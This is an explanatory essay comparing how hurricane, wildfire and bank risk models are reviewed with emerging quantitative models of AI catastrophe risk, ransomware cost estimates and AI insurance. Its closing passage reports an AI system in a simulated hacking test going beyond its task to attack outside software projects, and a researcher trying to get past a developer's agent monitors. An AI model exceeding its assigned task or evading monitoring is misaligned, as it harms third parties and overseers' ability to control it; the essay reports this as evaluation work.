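| Event rates | Simulated landfalls against the public storm record | Rates of storms too rare to appear in the record |
| Wind speeds | Reconstructions of past storms against weather stations | Winds where gauges failed or never existed |
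| Damage | Its own claims, if it kept the policy records | Other insurers' claims and how the vendor used them |
| Policy terms | Simple portfolios that staff can calculate by hand | That the software handles complex contracts correctly |
| The whole model | Changes to settings, and results from a rival model | That the models don't share the same error |

### From findings to adjustments

The insurer adopts the model with the five-year rates and storm surge included. Its own analysis had cast doubt on the five-year rates, but it prefers to be cautious. It expects a few more active seasons to provide evidence for or against RMS's assumption. That is optimistic, since it can take decades to tell such similar rates apart.

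The example also lists what the model leaves out: levee failure outside New Orleans and Galveston, inland flooding, and the income a client loses when a supplier has to close. The model also treats each building as undamaged, even if another hurricane has just hit it. Insurers had lost money because of similar omissions in Thailand and Christchurch shortly before Lloyd's published the example.

The insurer doesn't adjust for any of these omissions. Its one specific adjustment, reclassifying schools, lowers its estimated losses, while including most of the omitted items would raise them. The cautious hurricane rates may offset some of this, but nobody has calculated whether they do. A better validation would give at least a rough dollar range for each important omission, or explain why the insurer can't.

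### Solvency II and "certified" models

Lloyd's wrote its example for insurers subject to the European Union's Solvency II rules. These require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, which is why the 1-in-200-year loss matters so much to European insurers. Heinrich and colleagues, who simulated an industry with few risk models, wrote that Solvency II requires insurers to use only certified risk models.

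Under the EU's Solvency II directive, adopted in 2009, an insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula or ask its supervisor to approve an internal model, which is the insurer's own system for calculating the capital it needs. A vendor's catastrophe model may be part of that system, but the directive does not create a list of certified vendor models. Under Article 126, an insurer that uses an outside firm's model or data must still meet all the requirements for internal models. These cover statistical quality, calibration, validation and documentation, and the insurer must also show that it uses the internal model in running its business.

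Supervisors approve a particular insurer's use of a vendor model, and another insurer can't simply rely on that approval. Lloyd's likewise told insurers that they did not need to judge a model separately from their portfolio, and that the same principles applied whether the model came from a vendor, a broker or an in-house team.

Even so, the rules could discourage insurers from using unusual models, as the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party feared.

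### How American regulators advise banks

American banks also rely on models they did not build. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a new version of the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance of the same name from the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

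Both versions divide validation into three parts. Suppose a bank buys a flood model to estimate which of its mortgages are at risk. To assess conceptual soundness, the bank asks whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for that purpose, including whether the model accounts for possible levee failures. For outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's estimates with actual flood damage. For ongoing monitoring, it keeps checking whether the model suits its business, for example after the bank starts lending in a region where the vendor had little data.

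Outcomes analysis can do little to test a bank's estimate of a 1-in-200-year flood. Under the 2011 guidance, banks that lacked the data to validate a model were to say so in reports to senior management and limit the danger in other ways. The 2026 version mentions limited data mostly as a reason why validation will differ from one model to another.

The regulators also ask for "effective challenge", which means that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. Those experts need enough technical knowledge to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for managers to act. A statistician whose bonus depends on the model's approval would not be independent enough, however skilled.

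The 2011 guidance warned that managers are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The 2026 version leaves out this warning. JPMorgan's investment office adopted its faulty value-at-risk model less than a year after regulators published the 2011 guidance. This shows that good advice on validation doesn't ensure that a bank will follow it, though the guidance may have prevented other failures.

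It also leaves out the regulators' 2011 warning that picking an extreme result from a model may not be cautious if the model's whole range is wrong. An insurer would be making this mistake if it treated the top of RMS's range for its 1-in-100-year hurricane loss as a cautious figure.

### A lighter vendor section

The Federal Reserve and the other two regulators expect the 2026 guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or makes a bank unsafe. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but it repeatedly mentioned "supervisory expectations", and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that this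 left its force unclear.

The vendor section changed considerably:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require evidence of how the vendor designed and tested the model | Banks should understand the model's design, data and performance, though vendors may withhold code, data or methods |
| Vendor's continuing work | Banks should expect vendors to monitor performance and disclose the results | Not mentioned |
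| No access to code | Rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models | No specific advice in the vendor section |
| Checks against outcomes | Use the bank's own outcomes | Check outcomes and monitor the model |
| Bank's changes to the model | Document and justify them | Document, justify and evaluate them |
| Loss of the vendor | Keep knowledge in-house and have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

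Under both versions, a bank remains responsible for a model it bought. But under the older text, a bank could tell a reluctant vendor that regulators expected the bank to obtain test results and a list of the model's limitations. A large bank may still be able to insist on these, but a smaller one now has a weaker argument. Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before giving up contingency plans.

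Neither version addresses the use of similar models across the industry. Regulators ask each bank to consider whether several of its own models share assumptions or data. A bank could do this well and still use the same faulty vendor model as all its competitors.

The 2026 guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, but banks must rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

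### Florida's public review

Banks usually keep their model validation internal, but Florida reviews hurricane models partly in public because insurers use them to justify what they charge homeowners. The state legislature created a commission to review the models in 1995, and nine organisations have since had at least one hurricane model accepted. The commission's current rules are in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025).

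The commission updates its standards every odd-numbered year. They cover meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software, along with general matters such as staff qualifications and the use of AI. Vendors had until 1 November 2026 to enter their models for review under the 2025 standards. The commission plans to conduct site visits between January and April 2027 and hold votes between May and July.

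A vendor first submits a long document with a response to each standard. The commission's professional team then reviews it. The team is a group of outside specialists led by Mark Johnson, who worked with Charles Watson on the 972 hurricane models. Its members look for gaps in the document and send the vendor questions. They then visit the vendor, usually for several days, to inspect code and data and watch the model run. Watching the run makes it harder for the vendor to adjust the model just to produce good answers for the review.

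For Verisk's most recent review, the team visited from 24 to 27 March 2025 and did further work on 3 April, according to the *Professional Team Report* (2025). Reviewers also check changes made after a model is submitted. Before visiting Florida International University, the commission's team (2025) asked it to explain any change to the model since submission and to give the difference in every cell of any revised form.

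If a model fails a standard, the review team can comment on the vendor's proposed correction but may not tell the vendor how to fix the problem. This probably helps keep the models different, since reviewers can't push every vendor towards their own preferred method.

The commission hears trade secrets in a closed meeting. The vendor hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves. Members then vote in public on each group of standards, and a model must meet all of them. A vendor can appeal if its model fails.

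Five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant in November 2025, including those reserved for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The professional team had specialists in all three subjects, but its members don't vote. The vacancies left the commission with fewer people able to question the team's advice than the law intended.

### What Florida requires vendors to disclose

Much of a vendor's submission becomes public, including average losses by ZIP code, losses with return periods of up to 10,000 years, and the probability distributions behind the simulated storms. Vendors must also identify the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty in their results.

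Under the 2025 standards, vendors must compare modelled losses with insurers' claims from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, and from Helene and Milton where data exist. One comparison uses claims from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The vendor can treat that comparison as a trade secret, so the public may never see one of the most useful tests of the model's damage estimates.

The standards are strictest about simulation error, which matters relatively little. This error must be below 2.5% of each county's average loss. The difference between modelled and historical average losses only has to be "reasonable" by statistical norms, so a model can pass with a substantial error in its event rates. A century of storms provides too little data to justify a much stricter limit.

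The commission says the models it accepts are accurate and reliable. It defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and a reliable model as one that consistently gives statistically similar results without known bias. Under these definitions, a model can count as accurate even if its 1-in-200-year loss is wrong by half, as long as nobody can show the error. The commission's approval is therefore evidence that competent people checked the model, but it does not measure how close the estimates are to the truth.

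Florida law also bars insurers from adjusting an accepted model when they use it to justify their rates. This stops them from making changes just to raise premiums, but it also stops them from correcting faults they find, even though Lloyd's would treat such corrections as part of good validation.

### The public hurricane model

Florida also has a public model, built at Florida International University. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers supply loss data for its development, and the state's insurance regulator can use it to check their requests for higher premiums. The model has to pass the same review as commercial models, and the commission approved it on 17 August 2007, as the law firm Colodny Fass reported in *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds Meetings* (2007).

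The public model gives the regulator an estimate from a team that doesn't depend on sales to insurers. If an insurer's chosen model estimates twice the public model's loss for a town, the regulator can ask why. The public model could be wrong, because its developers rely on the same short hurricane record as the vendors.

### California admits wildfire models

California only recently allowed insurers to use catastrophe models to set wildfire rates. Before that, it required them to base the catastrophe part of home-insurance rates on average losses over at least 20 years. Insurers complained that this method didn't account for growing fire risk, and several large ones stopped selling new home policies in the state.

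California's insurance department changed the rules in December 2024, weeks before the Los Angeles fires. In return for being allowed to use models, large insurers have to commit to covering more homes in fire-prone areas. In 2025, the department finished its first reviews of models from Verisk, Moody's and KCC.

The case for the change is similar to Clark's case for hurricane models in 1986. A 20-year average can jump after one severe fire season and fall when that season drops out, even if the risk hasn't changed. A model can also use information about vegetation, slopes and roofs that old claims don't contain. But wildfire models have been used in rate setting for a much shorter time than hurricane models. Fires also depend on power lines, firefighting and how houses ignite one another, so a long weather record would not be enough to validate a model.

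In Florida, a commission separate from the insurance regulator judges the model and the regulator then considers the rates, while California's insurance department does both. That may be quicker, but the department is under pressure to bring insurers back to the state, which could make it harder to reject a model they want. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog has objected that the public can't properly examine private models. California has begun work on a public wildfire model, which could eventually give regulators a second estimate.

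### Does review make models more accurate?

Florida's long experience, which should provide the best evidence on this question, shows more about disclosure than about accuracy. Heitfield found that models the state's commission has accepted still give very different losses for the same places. Even statewide, accepted models' estimates of average annual hurricane loss under the 2009 standards ranged from $3.5 billion for RMS to $5.3 billion for Applied Research Associates, according to figures reproduced by Lloyd's.

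At least one of those averages must have been wrong by a fifth or more. The review may still have helped, because the models might have differed even more without it.

Review can find some kinds of error. A specialist who inspects the code may notice that it uses the wrong units, or that stronger construction increases the modeled damage. Vendors know that the team is coming, so they have a reason to check their work beforehand, and the commission recommends that they do a detailed audit of their own. But the commission's list of accepted models doesn't show how many models failed, how many errors reviewers found, or how much the corrections changed the losses.

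Those figures would be useful evidence. If reviewers regularly found mistakes that changed a county's average loss by 10%, that would be a strong argument for inspecting code and against trusting models that nobody had inspected. If they mostly found typing errors in forms, the review would protect homeowners much less.

A better test would compare reviewed and unreviewed models on hurricanes that struck after the vendors had finished the models. Vendors can adjust their models to fit the hurricanes named in the standards, so a good match with Irma or Ian is weaker evidence than a good prediction for a new storm. Even this test would mainly assess the models' damage estimates. Reviewers have no more data than vendors on how often rare hurricanes occur, so they can only check whether the vendor has used the data sensibly.

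The clearest benefit of Florida's review is that outsiders such as Heitfield can see how much the models disagree. An insurer that had seen only its own vendor's estimate might not have known that another approved model's estimate was half as large.

### Secrecy and openness

Vendors have a good reason not to publish everything. Developing a model takes years of research, and the Florida Senate accepted that if a vendor published its model in full, a competitor could copy it and the model would lose its value to the vendor. Fewer firms might then build models, and insurers would have less choice. Florida's vendors refused to reveal trade secrets in public meetings, where their competitors could listen. The legislature created an exemption for those secrets in 2005 and made it permanent in 2019.

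Secrecy might also keep models more independent of each other. A vendor that could read a rival's code might copy its methods, including its mistakes. But vendors already use much of the same data and published research, and staff move between firms, so secrecy probably prevents only some of this copying.

Because vendors keep their models secret, few people can look for errors in them. Florida's professional team has 11 members and spends a few days at each vendor. If a model were open, university researchers could replace its wind formula or event rates and see how much the losses changed, as Watson and Johnson did with published components. A buyer could also find out whether two models disagreed because of scientific uncertainty or because one had a bug.

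Open models already exist. The Global Earthquake Model Foundation publishes the code of its OpenQuake software, and researchers at ETH Zurich publish CLIMADA, which estimates losses from storms and other hazards. Insurers helped create Oasis, an open-source system for running catastrophe models. Open software doesn't guarantee an open model, though, because a vendor can run its model on Oasis and keep its event set and damage functions secret.

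Making a model open doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it either, because checking a large model is skilled, tedious work that somebody has to pay for. A closed model that Florida's team has inspected may contain fewer mistakes than an open one that nobody has read carefully.

Vendors could publish parts of a model without giving away the rest. Event rates are the best place to start, because insurers can't check them against their own claims. The rates also come largely from public storm records, so publishing them would probably harm a vendor less than publishing damage functions built from its clients' private claims. If a vendor listed the annual rate of each severe storm in its event set, a buyer could double the rates it doubted and see how its 1-in-200-year loss changed.

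## Quantitative models of catastrophic risk from AI

The inputs to the best-documented AI risk models are published, so anyone who doubts a number can change it and recalculate the result. This openness matters more for these models than for hurricane models, because hurricane modellers have storm records, wind measurements and insurance claims to work from, while AI risk modellers often have only the opinions of a few experts.

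### From hazard to harm

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into building scenarios and estimating risk. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation. A scenario traces each step from a hazard, such as an AI system that can write malicious software, to a harm, such as a week-long factory shutdown. Analysts can work back from the harm through its possible causes, which gives a fault tree, or forward from one event through its possible outcomes, which gives an event tree. They then estimate the probability of each step and the size of the harm.

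AI companies mostly test what a system can do and add safeguards if it passes some threshold, without going on to model the risk of a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues object that a test score measures a source of risk, not the risk itself, which also depends on who uses the system and how well the victims defend themselves.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this framework into a procedure. The modeller chooses a scenario, breaks it into quantities that someone can estimate, and sets a baseline for each quantity in a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass a given test. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them:

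expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Even the baseline can be hard to establish. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime differed by several orders of magnitude when Lukosiute (2026) set out to narrow them in *Global Cybercrime Damages*.

### A ransomware model, worked through

SaferAI has applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) documents one of them in more detail than the others. In that attack, criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The table gives the main inputs for the baseline without AI.

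| Input | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom paid per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps, such as gaining entry, obtaining an administrator's privileges and copying the data out. The most likely values for each step's probability of success range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

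Such a figure depends heavily on judgement, for example in estimating the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminals and gangs that rent ransomware from larger groups, an estimate extrapolated from one well-known group. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of ten, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the gangs still included both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Changing only this input from its low to its high value raises the estimated annual harm from $10 million to $410 million.

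Three methods gave different estimates of the number of attempts: 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. The model uses 200. The estimate of 350 assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's success rate is 6.4%, which would raise that estimate to about 550.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how each input would change if the gang had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's public summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for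 one scenario.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different security specialists. As a check, they also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total harm were far higher than the simulated experts', in some cases over ten times as high. The table shows the simulated experts' results for ransomware.

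| AI available to the gangs | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The high figure for late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did. Five personas played by one AI system are likely to share its mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging all five reduces the standard error by only 4%.

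The simulated experts also produced an odd result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. Their written reasons mention that an unreliable tool can mislead a skilled attacker, which is plausible. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the shape of the ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculated the average from a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*:

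average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, so its average is 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might answer 5, 12 and 30. The most likely value has risen, but the average has fallen to 13.8 because the expert's maximum is much lower than the baseline's.

None of these figures is the kind of tail estimate that insurers buy. The $1.75 billion is a high guess at the average annual harm, not a 1-in-20-year loss, and the model does not give the probability that losses in one year exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer that probability, and that damage per attack probably has a long tail that experts find hard to judge. Ransomware attacks on mid-sized companies are also not catastrophes. The nine scenarios include sabotage of large infrastructure,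 but SaferAI had yet to model biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

### When one cause makes every step more likely

A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, so its estimated probability depends heavily on whether they tend to go wrong together. Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

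Now suppose there is a 5% chance of some common cause, such as criminals obtaining an AI system that helps them at every step, and that it raises each safeguard's chance of failure to 80%. For each safeguard still to fail 10% of the time overall, its chance of failure without the common cause must be *q*, where

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.1

This gives *q* ≈ 0.063. The chance that all four fail is then

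0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.063⁴ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2%, some 200 times the independent figure. Almost all of it comes from the common cause. The correlation between any two failures is only about 0.29, and tests of one safeguard at a time would find nothing wrong, since each still fails 10% of the time. A weaker common cause also matters. If it raised each chance to 50% instead of 80%, the joint probability would be about 0.3%, still more than 30 times the independent figure.

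Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the attacker has completed the previous ones. In the example, the correct answers would be 10%, 36%, 72% and 79%, whose product is again about 2%. The method works if experts raise their estimates that much as they imagine the attacker advancing. An expert who thinks about each step separately and answers 10% four times will bring the error back.

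The method also treats the main inputs as independent once an expert has set their ranges. But if AI makes attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them. Suppose attackers are equally likely to make 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate or 3,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 120 successful attacks, but the true average is 160.

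### Stories about disasters that have not happened

SaferAI's models can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to enlarge that set. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. It proposes that one team keep writing detailed stories of possible AI disasters while insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

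The US terrorism insurance programme set a good precedent for estimating the cost of something that has never happened. It sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. However, the programme did not ask how likely the attack was, and for AI disasters the probability is at least as hard to estimate as the cost.

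Carpenter and colleagues begin with a compound Poisson model, which insurers also use for other risks. The number of catastrophes in a period, *N*, is random with an average rate of λ a year, and each catastrophe causes a random loss, *Z*:

total loss = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*

The expected annual loss is λ times the average loss per catastrophe. The chance that at least one catastrophe in a year costs more than *x* is 1 − exp(−λ × P(*Z* > *x*)). Hurricane modellers use the same formula, but with the summed rates of the storms that cost more than *x* in place of λ × P(*Z* > *x*).

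Suppose AI catastrophes happen once every ten years on average and cost an average of $50 billion each, so the expected loss is $5 billion a year. The table compares two assumptions about how losses spread around the $50 billion average. The exponential curve is Carpenter and colleagues' simplest case, and the Pareto curve, with an exponent of 1.5, has a much longer tail.

| Annual chance of a catastrophe costing more than | Exponential losses | Pareto losses |
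|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| $500 billion | 0.0005% | 0.06% |

The two versions have the same frequency and average cost, but their probabilities of a $500 billion disaster differ by a factor of more than 130. Carpenter and colleagues also allow many other curves, but underwriters would need a great many well-judged scenarios to choose between them.

A detailed story helps an underwriter estimate the damage but makes the probability harder to use. The chance of a bomb at the exact corner and time in the story is close to zero, so the underwriter has to estimate the chance of any similar attack. The groups of similar attacks also have to be defined so that they don't overlap. Otherwise the total will count some disasters twice.

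Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could also calm excessive fears, because underwriters would give far-fetched stories low probabilities. They want the storytellers and underwriters to work independently, which seems wise, since a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. A scenario that nobody imagines still adds nothing to the estimated total risk, as happened with the Tohoku earthquake in vendors' models of Japan.

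### Cyber-catastrophe models and the CrowdStrike outage

The catastrophe models that insurers already buy for cyber risk are the nearest commercial precedent for models of AI risk. A cyber catastrophe, like a future AI failure, can hit thousands of companies around the world at once because they use the same software.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals. CyberCube, which sells cyber-catastrophe models, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, while the broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, apart from Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10–20% of that, or about $540 million to $1.1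 billion.

The ranges overlap, which is fairly good for a new field, although the highest figure is five times the lowest and Parametrix's estimate covers fewer companies. Like AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, these figures came after the event, so they test the models' estimates of damage but not of frequency. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half. A failure that lasted days could cost far more, partly because many policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours.

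### What insurers cover, and a proposal to cover more

Most insurance against AI losses is accidental. Existing cyber and liability policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage". Some insurers have begun adding exclusions. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models and drafts standard policy wording, has issued optional clauses for use from 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers sell explicit cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Trout and colleagues describe the explicit cover now emerging as early and inconsistent.

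They propose that the industry build a proper market, with shared incident records, technical standards, clearer contracts and new catastrophe models. They believe large companies could buy explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. They also ask modelling firms to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, which suggests that insurers can't yet buy adequate ones.

Many of the people behind the proposal would gain from such a market. Trout and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's Analytics, part of the group that owns RMS. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be among the insured, each employ one author. The list also includes academics and policy researchers, and not every author endorses every claim. These interests are a reason to be wary of the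 2030 forecast and of the claim that a catastrophe causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars. They are less reason to doubt the report's warnings about how hard AI is to insure, because those warnings don't help to sell policies.

The most serious of those warnings is about shared failures. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying AI systems for more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of these suppliers for now, which means the policies they hope to see would not cover the event most like a hurricane. For the largest disasters, such as biological attacks or loss of control over AI, they suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government support.

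Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can price ordinary AI cover from past claims, because the systems change too fast. They want insurers to use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" instead. Insurers would then have to estimate losses from those scores, which SaferAI's experts found hard to do, and an insurer that gets the estimate wrong will misprice every policy that depends on the same test.

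### What experts forecast

People who want a probability of AI catastrophe usually turn to surveys. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%, but the averages were far higher because some gave very large figures. Another group of respondents was asked only about extinction or loss of power caused by a failure to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though the broader question includes that outcome and so must be at least as likely. Differences in wording can evidently double the median answer.

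The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. After months of discussion, when each group knew the other's arguments, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

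The answers to some of the tournament's shorter-term questions are now known, and both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' lower risk estimates, but predicting a mathematics result differs from predicting whether capable AI will kill people. The superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a year or so, so their record is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

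Forecasters can be more useful on narrower questions. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, combines a risk model with a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The respondents considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the kind of exploits that only elite hackers can now produce. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

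These estimates cover the consequences of a capability, but not how likely it is to become widely available. Testing them against outcomes will also be slow. For example, if AI raised the annual chance of such a worm from 5% to 15%, a year without one would be only about 1.1 times as likely at the lower figure as at the higher one.

### Are the numbers worth having?

SaferAI's main argument for quantifying AI risk comes from nuclear power. The American nuclear regulator published its first probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator withdrew support for some of its findings in 1979. But *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* credits the study with forcing engineers to write down their assumptions, and with showing that sequences of minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident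 at Three Mile Island began with such minor faults.

The nuclear precedent supports building these models more than it supports trusting their total risk estimates. Nuclear engineers could measure how often valves and pumps failed, and they could pool experience across plants. With about 400 reactors running, a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies roughly one such accident every 25 years, so a serious underestimate would eventually show up. SaferAI, by contrast, has not yet compared its cyber models with real incidents.

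A reader of SaferAI's summary doubted that the multiplication adds anything, and suggested that security experts would do better if asked directly how much damage a new AI system would cause. This could be right, especially if attacks surge once they become profitable. Researchers could test it by having some experts estimate last year's ransomware losses directly and others estimate them step by step. Until someone does, the best reason to prefer the longer method is that a critic can see which step is wrong. Someone who thinks there are 30 gangs instead of ten can triple the result, but couldn't make that correction if given only a forecast of $102 million.

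People may mistake the total for a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers too much weight merely because they look precise. Murray and colleagues say that nobody should base decisions directly on their figures without further validation, but they hope that regulators will one day set limits in terms of expected harm. If a regulator allowed an AI system to add no more than $1 billion a year to ransomware losses in this scenario, the model could not show whether late-2025 systems or a system that solves every test task met the limit. The ranges for both include total losses above and below $1 billion.

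More research may narrow those ranges, but AI risk will still differ from hurricane risk because attackers can learn to get past defences. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a criminal whose first 100 fraudulent emails fail and who uses those failures to write a better one. If each email had a constant 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 emails would be 18%. If the criminal learned enough from the first 100 to raise the success rate to 2% for each of the rest, that chance would be 88%. Defenders learn too, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant. They also assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added. Both assumptions tend to exaggerate the harm.

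AI risk modellers have no loss record comparable to the century of storms that hurricane modellers already consider too short. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. But that limit applies to years when attackers had no AI help or had weaker AI than they have now, so even if it is correct for those years, it could be much too low for the next one.

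The systems also change faster than anyone can model them. SaferAI's "state of the art" was the AI of autumn 2025. By April 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. They report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. SaferAI's survey of human experts took eight weeks for one scenario. Surveying experts on all nine scenarios, one after another, would take more than 16 months. At that rate of doubling, agents could by then complete tasks about 16 times as long as when the surveys began.

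## What outside tests of AI systems can show about rare failures

Outside evaluators measure what an AI system can do, how it behaves in scenarios they set up, and how well its developer's safeguards work. Tests of AI systems don't measure harm directly, so SaferAI's experts had to convert test scores into estimates of harm.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI systems can do. In one test, a system tries to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

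AISI also gives systems a task and observes what else they do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave the OpenAI system before its release. Another AI system simulated everything Astra could reach, so Astra could do no real damage. Astra went beyond the exercise and completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

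A staff member of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

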